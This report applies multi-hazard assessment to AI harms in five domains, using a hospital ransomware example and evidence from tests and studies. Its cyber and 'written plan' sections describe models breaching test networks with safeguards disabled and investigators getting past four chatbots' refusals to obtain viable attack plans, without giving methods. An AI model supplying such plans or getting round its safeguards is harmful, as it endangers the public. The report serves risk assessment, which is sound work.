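# How AI hazards interact, and how to prepare for several at once

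## Hazards, risk and the ways hazards interact

Multi-hazard assessment is the study of several hazards together, including how one changes another. Disaster scientists developed it for places that face, for example, both earthquakes and floods. Researchers now link artificial intelligence (AI) to harm in five domains: cyber security, biology, military affairs, mental health and the economy. Specialists in each domain mostly study only their own. Multi-hazard assessment is designed to answer questions such as whether those harms affect one another, and whether several together could do damage that none would do alone. In this field, words such as "hazard" and "risk" have narrower meanings than in everyday speech.

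### A hospital without computers

Suppose a regional hospital is in the third week of a respiratory disease outbreak and its wards are full. Overnight, criminals encrypt the hospital's files and demand money for the key. By morning, staff have no access to electronic patient records, prescriptions or laboratory results.

The outbreak and the cyberattack are both hazards. A hazard is a potential source of harm, whether or not harm has occurred, so a cyberattack was a hazard to this hospital even before anyone launched one. *Hazard*, an entry in the terminology of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), similarly defines a hazard as a "process, phenomenon or human activity" that may cause injury, damage or disruption.

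Exposure means the people, services and assets that a hazard could reach. The disease could reach the patients and staff, and the attack could reach the machines on the hospital's network and everyone who depends on them. The United Nations terminology ties exposure to location in hazard-prone areas, which works better for floods than for network attacks, because an attacker can reach a network from another continent as easily as from next door.

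Vulnerability is how badly the hazard harms those people, services and assets when it reaches them. A hospital that keeps a recent offline copy of its records is as exposed as a neighbouring hospital without one, but much less vulnerable. UNDRR's *Vulnerability* (2017) attributes vulnerability to physical, social, economic and environmental factors. At a hospital, these might include old software, frail patients and a budget with no money for spare equipment.

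Response capacity is the staff, equipment, money, authority and public trust available to limit harm and recover. Here it includes nurses who remember how to run a ward on paper and a manager with the power to send ambulances elsewhere.

Risk is the possible losses from a hazard together with how likely they are. PreventionWeb's *Hazard*, a page on an information site for disaster specialists, defines risk as hazard times exposure times vulnerability. This is a reminder that risk is zero if any factor is zero, more than a way to calculate it, since there are no units for multiplying a hospital's old software by its number of beds. The United Nations definition adds capacity, which matters a great deal at the hospital because both hazards draw on the same capacity. The nurses who would have carried paper charts between departments are busy at the bedside or at home sick. The expected loss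 is therefore higher, even though the attack is no more sophisticated than it would have been in a quiet month and the disease may be no more infectious.

Writers on AI sometimes place the hazard a step earlier. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats a model's capability as the hazard, the release of a chemical or biological agent as the event, and mass injury and death as the consequence. That choice suits developers, who can test a capability before anyone misuses it. In the hospital example, the hazard would be a model's ability to help with intrusions, and the attack would be the event. Both usages are defensible, but anyone comparing two lists of AI hazards should check which one each list uses.

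AI could enter the hospital's troubles, or a wider emergency around them, through any of the five domains:

- In cyber security, AI can find flaws in software and carry out parts of an intrusion, and it can do similar work for defenders.
- In biology, AI could give a malicious person technical help with making or spreading a pathogen.
- In military affairs, AI can sort intelligence and propose targets, which may leave people less time to check a decision before they act on it.
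- In mental health, chatbots hold long private conversations with people in distress and may reinforce a delusion or an intention to self-harm.
- In the economy, AI can do work that firms now pay people to do, and some of those people may lose jobs or income.

Lists of catastrophic AI risks tend to differ. Chin examines six: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; sudden loss of control over AI; gradual loss of control; environmental risk; and geopolitical risk. Chin does not list mental health separately, and treats unemployment as the start of a chain in which mass job losses lead to political instability.

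### Six ways for harms to fall together

Two harms can occur close together for quite different reasons, and the reasons call for different remedies.

| Relation | What happens | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering | One harmful event causes another | The attack shuts down the refrigeration controls, and the vaccine stock spoils |
| Amplification | One hazard makes another more likely or more damaging without directly causing it | Test results arrive late, so infected patients stay longer on open wards and the disease spreads further |
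| Common cause | One fault or condition produces several failures, which need not affect one another | A supplier's faulty update disables the hospital's records and the city's ambulance dispatch |
| Coincidence in time | Unrelated events overlap | Criminals who know nothing of the outbreak happen to strike in its worst week |
| Consecutive events without recovery | A second event arrives before people have recovered from the first | The outbreak ends, and the attack comes two weeks later, with the staff exhausted and the overtime budget spent |
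| Dampening | One harm reduces another | A minor attack last year persuaded the hospital to keep offline copies, so this one costs it a day instead of a month |

A compound event is two or more harmful events that overlap in time or follow each other too closely for recovery in between. The events need not be causally related.

The hardest distinction to draw is between triggering and amplification. Gill and Malamud (2016), in *Hazard interactions and interaction networks (cascades) within multi-hazard methodologies*, distinguish them by a threshold. A triggering event pushes conditions past the point at which a second event happens. An event that only raises the probability of another moves conditions towards that point without reaching it. They accept that the boundary is not sharp, and one earthquake can do both. The magnitude 7.8 earthquake in Nepal in April 2015 triggered thousands of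 landslides within minutes and days. It also weakened slopes that had held, making them more likely to collapse in later monsoon rains. Before an earthquake, a planner can say only that it might trigger landslides, and people learn afterwards which ones it triggered.

Interactions can also run in both directions. A landslide can block a river, and the water that rises behind it then breaks down the blockage and may start new slides. A third factor can also act on the link between two hazards. In examples from Gill and Malamud, urban growth worsens the flooding that storms trigger, while a storm can hold back the fires that follow the collapse of a building. They call these effects catalysis and impedance, which correspond roughly to amplification and dampening. The match is loose for dampening because, in human affairs, it often works through learning, which rain on a fire does not involve.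 For example, people suffer a small harm and then protect themselves against a larger one.

### Why simultaneous harms do not prove interaction

Suppose that 100 hospitals each lose their computers once in a year, on independent, random days, and that an outbreak lasts 60 days. The outbreak covers about 16 per cent of the year, so about 16 of the hospitals should lose their computers during it by chance. A newspaper that listed those 16 would seem to have found a pattern, but the overlap would be a coincidence.

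Thirty such hospitals would call for an explanation, and there are several possibilities. The outbreak may amplify the risk of an outage, because attackers choose moments when a hospital is least able to refuse payment or because tired staff open fraudulent emails that they would normally delete. The two harms may also have a common cause, such as a winter staffing shortage that weakens both infection control and computer maintenance, without either harm affecting the other. The count also assumes that the outages are separate events. If one supplier's fault caused outages at all 100 hospitals on a single day during the outbreak, the overlap would be one coincidence, however many hospitals it affected.

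Hazards can make each other worse even when neither causes the other. On 27 May 2010 the volcano Pacaya erupted 30 kilometres from Guatemala City and dropped ash across much of it. Two days later Tropical Storm Agatha reached the country. The eruption did not cause the storm, but ash had blocked the city's already inadequate drains, and Gill and Malamud describe how this amplified the flooding. Anyone assessing a pair of hazards therefore needs to find out separately whether one changes the chance of the other and whether it changes the damage the other does. At the hospital, one hazard may well have no effect on the chance of the other, but it plainly changes the damage.

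### Where the classification comes from

The classification adapts work on natural hazards. Geographers were studying all the hazards at a place by the early 1970s, but many later assessments with "multi-hazard" in the title only overlaid maps of individual hazards. Gill and Malamud call this the multi-layer single-hazard approach and warn that it can underestimate risk or lead managers to set the wrong priorities. They also note that the two main international agreements on disaster risk, the Hyogo Framework for 2005–2015 and the Sendai Framework for 2015–2030, both called for multi-hazard work without defining it.

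In their own 2014 review, they examined all 441 ordered pairs of 21 natural hazards, from earthquakes to asteroid impacts, to see whether the first hazard could trigger the second or make it more probable. They found a possible interaction in 90 pairs. The first hazard could trigger the second in 78 pairs and make it more probable in 75, so 63 pairs could interact in both ways. They also rated how likely each triggering link was, giving a high rating to a storm setting off a landslide, for example, and a low one to a landslide setting off a volcanic eruption.

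The review identified no interaction in about four out of five combinations of natural hazards, even though these hazards share one physical planet. If natural hazards are any guide, an assessment that assumes every AI hazard affects every other will be wrong about most pairs.

UNDRR's 2017 terminology officially defines "multi-hazard" as both the selection of several major hazards that a country faces and the settings in which hazardous events may occur "simultaneously, cascadingly or cumulatively over time". The 302 separate profiles in the first United Nations hazard catalogue still paid limited attention to relations between hazards, according to *The multi-hazard context* (2025), a concept note for the catalogue's revision. The revised catalogue, UNDRR's *Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs)* (2025), adds a section on multi-hazard context. It describes 281 hazards, ranging from floods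 and wildfires to chemical spills, diseases and cyber threats.

Climate scientists came to the subject by asking why some floods and droughts did far more damage than any single cause would predict. *A typology of compound weather and climate events* (Zscheischler et al., 2020) sorts such events into four types. In a preconditioned event, an existing condition aggravates a hazard, as when heavy rain falls on ground that is already wet. In a multivariate event, several drivers or hazards lead to one impact. In a temporally compounding event, hazards come in succession. In a spatially compounding event, hazards strike connected places and add up to a joint impact. In the same way, if hospitals in three neighbouring cities lose their computers on the same day, none of them can take the others' patients.

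### What carries over to AI

Gill and Malamud set out four steps for studying natural hazards: identify and compare the hazards, characterise the interactions between them, examine what happens when they coincide, and work out how each one changes people's vulnerability to the next. This sequence carries over well to AI hazards because nothing in it depends on the hazards being natural. The practice of testing each pair of hazards for effects in both directions also carries over.

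The methods for quantifying links between hazards are harder to apply to AI hazards, mainly because people who intend harm adapt. A criminal can wait to attack until hospital wards are full, and can turn to another hospital when a city protects the first. Hazards may then coincide because someone chose the timing, whereas a volcanic eruption and a storm coincide by chance. Multi-hazard researchers have mostly set this problem aside. Gill and Malamud leave terrorism, arson and aspects of warfare out of their categories, though they acknowledge that a bomb could break a dam and cause a flood. UNDRR excludes armed conflict from its definition of a hazard, so much of the military domain falls outside the standard vocabulary.

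AI also changes within months, so records of past incidents go out of date quickly. An analyst can estimate the chance of earthquake-triggered landslides from a 50-year catalogue because slopes and fault lines have changed little in that time. In the two years since a recorded AI-assisted attack, attackers have replaced the models they used and hospitals have altered their defences. Hazards that did not interact then may interact now, and some that did may no longer do so.

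Past cases are also scarce. Gill and Malamud infer how hazards behave in general from large numbers of past events, and they caution that a single region may offer only a few, or none. For AI harms that cross from one domain into another, a nearly empty record is normal. Natural-hazard analysts forecasting over many decades can sometimes skip modelling interactions, because a long record of tsunamis already includes the ones that earthquakes caused. AI has no comparable record, so analysts have to argue for each link from tests, models and the few incidents available, and they should expect to get some of the links wrong.

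### Catastrophe, extinction and polycrisis

Catastrophic harm means mass death or the loss of essential services across a country or more, though writers set different thresholds. Chin's examples are several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. If a small country lost its electricity and hospitals for a season, that would be a catastrophe by the first definition but perhaps not by Chin's. Estimates of catastrophic risk are therefore comparable only when they use the same threshold.

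An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Chin treats existential risk as the subset of catastrophic risk in which the harm is permanent. A pandemic that killed ten million people would be a catastrophe by any definition, but survivors would rebuild, and humanity's long-term prospects could remain intact. Evidence that several AI hazards could together cause a catastrophe is therefore not yet evidence that they could cause an existential one.

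A polycrisis is a set of crises whose interactions make the total harm greater than the sum of the separate harms. Around 2008, for example, financial stress combined with tight oil supplies and older strains in food production, and bankruptcies, higher food prices and political unrest followed in many countries. The term describes how crises are connected more than how large they are, so the hospital's bad week could fit the pattern on a small scale without being catastrophic for anyone beyond the region. Critics reply that the word leads people to see connections between weakly related troubles, and that a crisis sometimes prompts cooperation that eases the next one, which would be dampening. The argument that AI could cause a polycrisis needs evidence that particular hazards worsen one another, not just a long list of things going wrong in the same year.

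## Describing the five hazards separately

An analyst has to know how bad a cyberattack and an outbreak would each be alone before asking whether the cyberattack would make the outbreak worse. A baseline entry records this for one hazard at a stated date. It covers who or what causes the harm, who is exposed, the unit of measurement, and the latest evidence and its quality.

The evidence falls into three grades. Observed harm has already happened to someone, such as a hospital losing its records for nine days. Capability shown in a test is something that a model, or a person using one, did under conditions a tester arranged. A forecast is a judgement about what will happen. Records of observed harm miss cases that nobody noticed, and people sometimes blame AI on weak evidence. Tests omit real-world obstacles, and sometimes also the help that a real attacker would have. Forecasts depend on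 whom the researchers asked and how they worded the question.

| Hazard | Who or what causes the harm | Who is exposed | Unit | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber security | Criminals and states using AI, or AI systems that exceed their instructions | Organisations with networks, and everyone who relies on them | Days of lost service; money lost | Strong tests; observed attacks with few published details |
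| Biology | A malicious person or group with technical help from AI | Potentially anyone, because infections spread | Infections; deaths | A randomised trial of 2025 models |
| Military affairs | Armed forces that use AI to choose or reach targets | Combatants, and civilians near them | Deaths and injuries, with civilians counted separately | Documented use; disputed accounts of AI's part in the harm |
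| Mental health | Chatbots, and the companies that design them | Heavy users, and people who are already ill | Psychotic episodes; suicide attempts and deaths; lasting dependence | Patient records and company counts, mostly without comparison groups |
| Economy | Employers who cut or stop hiring for work that AI can do | Workers in exposed jobs, especially new entrants | Jobs and income lost | Large payroll records; disputed cause |

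### Cyber security

The most detailed tests come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for testers to attack. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level hacking exercises. No model could complete any of these exercises before April 2025.

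Each exercise tests one skill, but a real intrusion combines many, so AISI built The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack would take human experts about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The models started with network access but no password, and had to obtain the scrambled form of a research department administrator's password. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models in its title succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

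Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Some headlines gave GPT-6.2 Astra's time as five hours, which was its fastest run. A baseline entry should record the medians, since a planner wants to know what an attacker can usually expect.

Several features made the test easier than a real attack. Nobody was defending the network, AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, and a wrongly configured router let the models pose as machines already inside the network. The testers had also disabled the models' safeguards, so the result measures what the models can do without them. But AISI expects that a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive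 Capabilities* reported that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said many working networks may be less secure than Zero Energy, but also warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

Observed harm belongs on a separate line of the entry. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) lists recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that some online services at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after an AI-powered hack. Neither outlet estimates the losses or describes what the AI did, so it is unclear how much of the harm to the department's users to attribute to AI.

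### Biology

For biology, the central question is whether AI helps untrained people do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026. They assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. The participants attempted physical laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus.

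The main measure was whether a participant completed the core sequence of tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (about 5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

With only nine successes in total, however, the trial could have missed a useful amount of help. When the researchers pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The interval around that estimate ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have modestly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect, but it cannot show that AI had no effect.

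It also tested models from the middle of 2025, and the gap on Zero Energy between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor shows that one generation of models can be a poor guide to the next. Laboratory work may change more slowly, since a novice with a better AI adviser still has to keep cells alive. A careful entry would record that AI gave novices no large advantage in 2025 and that its effect with late-2026 models is uncertain. The line for observed harm is empty because, as far as is publicly known, nobody has documented a biological attack that relied on AI.

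### From a written plan to an attack

In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, released the results of covert tests it ran that spring on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Its investigators posed as ordinary users and tested each chatbot once, two about an attack using explosives and two about an attack on the electrical grid. All four chatbots resisted somewhat, such as by refusing requests, but the investigators got past this and had usable information from each in under 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*.

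GAO showed the output to outside experts, who confirmed that the explosives would work and that the grid attacks would have an effect, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). AP's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* mentions mistakes in the plans, such as roads in the wrong place and high walls that would have hidden a target. GAO still judged the plans "largely viable."

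Four successes in four attempts show that a determined person could defeat the safeguards on those versions. They don't establish a reliable success rate, and GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance. GAO also did not compare the chatbots with an ordinary web search. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*, GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but considered the question of speed outside its scope. OpenAI also noted that the report did not consistently separate what ChatGPT contributed from what the investigators already knew or found elsewhere.

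An attacker with a sound plan still has most of the work to do. They must obtain materials without attracting attention, assemble them without an accident, reach the target and act before anyone intervenes. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's technology audits, acknowledged in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* that a chatbot cannot go to the shop for its user.

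Suppose an attack needs five more steps after the plan, and an amateur has an even chance at each. About 3 per cent of attempts would succeed. If good advice raised the chance at each step to 60 per cent, nearly 8 per cent would succeed, so advice can more than double the success rate even when most attempts still fail. These numbers are invented, and GAO's tests did not measure the real ones. The biology trial came closer, because its participants did the physical work, some of them without AI. An analyst should therefore record GAO's result in an entry as a test of safeguards and planning help, not as the probability of an attack.

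### Military affairs

The baseline is harder to set for armed forces because they intend their weapons to do harm. If AI helps an army hit a target it would have hit anyway, the death does not count toward the AI entry. The entry should include only the difference AI makes to who dies and how many, which outsiders can rarely observe.

The military use of AI is well documented. The US military's Maven Smart System gathers intelligence from many sensors and helps commanders find and choose targets. In Ukraine, software can steer a drone through the last part of its flight after jamming has cut the pilot's signal. In a 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, Bondar estimated that 70 to 80 per cent of such drones reach their target, compared with 10 to 20 per cent of those that a pilot steers throughout. These figures don't show how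 many of the people hit were civilians.

The best-known account of harm concerns Gaza. In 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources were six unnamed intelligence officers, some of whom said they spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. The deaths in Gaza are observed harm, but the evidence for AI's role in them is testimony that the military disputes.

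Tests of AI decision support are further removed from actual combat. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had language models play the leaders of nuclear-armed states in 21 simulated crises, and at least one side used a nuclear weapon in about 95 per cent of them. This does not show how likely a nuclear war is, because no real lives were at stake and a leader who consults a model need not follow its advice. It is still a reason to keep such advice out of nuclear decisions until it is better understood.

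### Mental health

OpenAI published the largest set of usage figures in October 2025. It estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first group was roughly 560,000 people and the other two were roughly 1.2 million each.

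OpenAI's figures mostly measure exposure, or how many vulnerable people the chatbot reaches, so it would be a mistake to record them as harm in a baseline entry. About one American adult in twenty reports serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many people in crisis among them. Estimating how many the chatbot made worse and how many it helped would require a comparison with similar people who did not use it. OpenAI also produced its figures itself, using its own definitions, and cautioned that such rare conversations are hard to detect.

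Østergaard and colleagues at Aarhus University in Denmark searched the clinical notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use appeared to have had harmful consequences, most often by worsening delusions. Doctors do not routinely ask patients about chatbots, so the true number is probably higher. But patients may also turn to a chatbot because they are becoming delusional, and it is seldom clear from notes written afterwards which came first.

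Fang and colleagues (2025) studied dependence in a four-week controlled experiment that randomly assigned 981 adults to different kinds of chatbot and conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. However, participants chose how long to use it, so the random assignment does not show whether heavy use causes loneliness or lonely people use chatbots more.

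### The economy

In the "Canaries" project at Stanford University, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen study payroll records. In their August 2026 update, they estimated that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

This is a relative gap, which readers easily mistake for a loss of 19 per cent of jobs, even though the update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement". Suppose an exposed occupation and a comparison group each start with 100 young workers. If the exposed occupation falls to 90 and the comparison group grows to 111, the gap is about 19 per cent, although the exposed occupation has lost only ten jobs. An entry should therefore give both the gap and the change in the number of people at work.

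The cause is also in dispute. Employers who hired too many programmers in 2021, or who found borrowing more expensive after 2022, would also have hired fewer beginners. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of chatbot use to Danish records and found no significant effect on earnings or hours in 11 exposed occupations. This is compatible with a drop in hiring of beginners, because firms can keep their present staff on the same hours and still hire fewer graduates, and the Danish data end earlier. For now, the evidence supports listing slower entry into some careers, and AI probably contributes to it, though how much is uncertain.

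### A forecast that covers all five

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Over three rounds between September and November 2025, each expert spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the following five years.

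The experts' average estimates gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome if governments and companies took no new measures. The highest estimates were 21.5 per cent for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks. When the experts assumed practical, cost-effective safeguards, both estimates fell to about 12 per cent, and five of the 24 risks stayed above 10 per cent.

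The definition of catastrophe is very broad. It covers any outcome that causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible such as privacy or democracy. A loss of $100 billion is about a third of one per cent of annual US output, and it could come from fraud that kills nobody. If the death and financial thresholds are equally bad, a life is worth $100,000. US regulators commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million, which would make a million deaths more than a hundred times as bad as a $100 billion loss. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent.

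The published percentages do not show which of these outcomes an expert had in mind. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* nevertheless opens with a one-in-five chance of dangerous capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions", and gives the full definition only further down. The scale also has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. The researchers raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after finding in a pilot that some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year, but they left the level below it ending at $10 billion.

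A second difficulty is that the categories overlap. The researchers note that an AI system helping to make a biological weapon could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". The chance of at least one disaster under these two headings would be about 21.5 per cent if they covered exactly the same disasters, and 42.5 per cent if no disaster fell under both and the two never happened together. The survey had no question about this joint probability. "Competitive dynamics", at 16.6 per cent, overlaps in another way, because a race between developers causes harm largely through the unsafe systems that other headings already cover. The top five percentages add up to almost 90, but the total is meaningless because the categories overlap.

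The study's headings also do not match the five hazards in this report. Cyberattacks, biological weapons and autonomous weapons share a single figure of 21 per cent, and the study provides no way to divide it among the three. The heading closest to mental health, "overreliance and unsafe use", ranked 20th for severity but 8th when the whole panel named its top concerns.

The experts rated only the risks they claimed to know, so each figure comes from between 34 and 163 people. They were specialists in AI risk, many of whom had volunteered, and in earlier research such experts gave extreme outcomes higher odds than experienced forecasters did. Estimates from earlier tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent, though with a far stricter threshold of about 800 million deaths. All the survey answers also predate the cyber results of 2026, which might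 have raised some of them. The survey is useful evidence of what worries specialists and which risks they expect safeguards to reduce, but its percentages are too loosely defined to use as the probability line in any of the five entries.

### Counting each harm once, in a stated unit

The same two problems arise whenever someone puts several entries side by side. In the earlier example of the hospital that lost its computers during an outbreak, suppose the attack cost the hospital $8 million in cancelled operations, and a patient died after a late test result. The cyber analyst enters one death and $8 million. The economist, who is tracking lost output, enters the $8 million again, and the health analyst enters the death again. The entries then add up to two deaths and $16 million.

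The remedy is to give each loss one row that describes who suffered it and lists every contributing hazard in a separate column. The patient's death then appears once, with both "cyberattack" and "outbreak" beside it. This also preserves the information an analyst needs to study the link between the two.

Adding unlike harms is harder to avoid, because people with a limited budget eventually have to choose which to reduce. Suppose one event kills five people and costs $10 million, while another kills nobody and costs $50 million. If each life is valued at $10 million, the first event is worse, with a total of $60 million. At $5 million a life, its total falls to $35 million and the second event is worse. At the $100,000 a life implied by the survey's thresholds, the five deaths add only $500,000. Distress also has to be converted to a common unit. Health economists often count years of healthy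 life lost, which requires deciding how much of a healthy year a person loses to psychosis or severe depression.

Reasonable people disagree about the rates for converting deaths, money and illness into a single measure, so an entry should keep the three in separate columns for as long as possible. Anyone who combines them should print the rates next to the total and show whether different rates would change the hazards' ranking.

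## Testing whether one hazard changes another

In the example of the hospital hit by a cyberattack during an outbreak, one patient's death is listed under both "cyberattack" and "outbreak". This does not establish that the cyberattack affected the outcome, because the patient might have died that week even with every computer working. To find out, an analyst has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the cyberattack. Such comparisons are rare for AI hazards, and most of the best evidence comes from events in which AI had no known role.

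### How to test a suspected link

An analyst starts by stating which hazard is thought to affect the other. For example, the claim that a ransomware attack raises the death rate among patients already in the hospital can be tested, while "cyberattacks and illness are connected" is too vague. The reverse claim, that an outbreak attracts attackers, needs its own evidence.

The analyst then names a mechanism, the steps by which harm in one domain causes harm in the other. If patients die because test results arrive late, deaths should rise most where the laboratory system fails and hardly at all where criminals only copy files.

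Before looking at the data, the analyst writes down what the data would show if there were no link. In this case, death rates would follow the same course at attacked hospitals as at similar hospitals that were not attacked. Finding a fair comparison group, here the similar hospitals, is usually the hardest part of the work.

The last step is to grade the evidence. "Observed with AI" means someone has documented the first hazard changing the second in a case where AI played a part. "Observed without AI" means the same mechanism has operated in a case with no known AI involvement. "Argued only" means the evidence for the link is reasoning, perhaps with tests of one of its steps. The Zero Energy range provided such a test. The models' success there makes serious cyberattacks more likely, but the test involved no patients. A grade describes only how well established a link is, so a link with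 the top grade may still have a tiny effect.

At each link the analyst should look for dampening as well.

### Cyber security to health

The evidence for this link is better than for any other. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies from 13 countries, along with Reddit posts by patients and staff, and listed 316 harms. At one French hospital, surgeons cancelled operations because staff could no longer verify that the instruments were sterile. Such a list helps identify how cyberattacks harm patients, but it cannot show how many of those patients would have been harmed without the attack.

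*Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) links ransomware attacks on US hospitals between 2016 and 2021 to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. Simply comparing deaths before and during an attack would mislead, because an attacked hospital turns ambulances away and so treats different patients. In an earlier draft, which covers 74 attacks on 163 hospitals, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay explain that they therefore studied patients who were already in hospital when the attack began.

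Patients in hospital on the day of an attack tend to be sicker than those whose stays ended in the preceding weeks, because sicker patients stay longer and so are more likely to be there on any given date. The same is true at the comparison hospitals, so this difference can be subtracted. Suppose that at attacked hospitals 3 per cent of the earlier patients died and 8 per cent of those present on the day of the attack, while at comparison hospitals the figures for the same dates were 3 and 6.8 per cent. The gap is 5 points at attacked hospitals and 3.8 at comparison hospitals, so the attack accounts for 1.2 points.

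According to the published results quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), in-hospital deaths rose by 34 to 38 per cent among patients already admitted when an attack began. The number of patients treated fell by 17 to 24 per cent in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Straw and colleagues report that the study estimates 69 to 76 Medicare patients died as a result, or about one a month.

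The estimated effect depends on the comparison group. In the draft, McGlave and colleagues found an increase of 0.77 percentage points when they compared attacked hospitals with others in the same state, and chance alone could have produced a result that large about 7 times in 100. The increase was 1.2 points when they used hospitals that criminals attacked later. Those hospitals are probably a closer match, because criminals do not seem to choose at random. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* gives average revenue of $361 million at attacked hospitals and $222 million at the rest. But most of the attacks came near the end of the period, which leaves few later victims to compare with.

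In the draft, the increase was larger, at 1.3 to 1.9 points, in the 31 attacks that news reports linked to diverted ambulances or delayed care, as one would expect if the loss of computers was killing people. However, there was no similar rise in deaths up to 30 days after discharge. Perhaps the attacks delayed some discharges, so that dying patients who would have gone home died on the ward instead, which would raise in-hospital deaths without adding to the total. Ransomware probably kills some patients, but the number is much less certain than the headline percentage makes it seem.

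An attack can also harm patients at hospitals the attackers did not target. According to Straw and colleagues, *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (Abouk and Powell, 2024) found a temporary fall in emergency visits at attacked hospitals and a rise at their neighbours. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) followed two emergency departments in San Diego while a nearby hospital group was under attack for a month in 2021. Ambulance arrivals rose by 35 per cent, the median wait rose from 21 to 31 minutes, and the number of patients who left without seeing a doctor more than doubled. Stroke patients did not wait longer for a scan or for treatment.

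This was a before-and-after study with no comparison group. Daily visits rose from 218 to 251 during the attack but averaged 239 in the four weeks after it, so some of the increase may have been seasonal. Pham and colleagues studied cardiac arrests at hospitals near the same attack. Survival with good brain function fell from 40 to 4.5 per cent for arrests outside hospital. However, 4.5 per cent corresponds to one survivor among 22 patients, so a few more survivors would have made the drop much smaller. McGlave and colleagues studied many more attacks and found no increase in deaths at neighbouring hospitals.

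A short attack may do little measurable harm. WannaCry, ransomware that spread worldwide in May 2017, infected 34 hospital trusts in England before a researcher stopped it the same evening. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) compared infected with uninfected trusts. Admissions fell by about 6 per cent and infected trusts cancelled some 13,500 extra appointments, but deaths in emergency departments did not differ. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, however, reports a higher mortality index for 2017 at trusts that WannaCry affected. A week of disruption is unlikely to have changed a full-year index much. More plausibly, trusts with neglected computers had other problems too.

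None of these studies identifies AI in the attacks, so the grade is "observed without AI". Much of the finding should still apply to attacks that use AI, because patients on a ward that has lost its records are in the same danger whether a person or a model carried out the intrusion. Nobody has measured whether AI increases the number of hospital attacks or makes them last longer.

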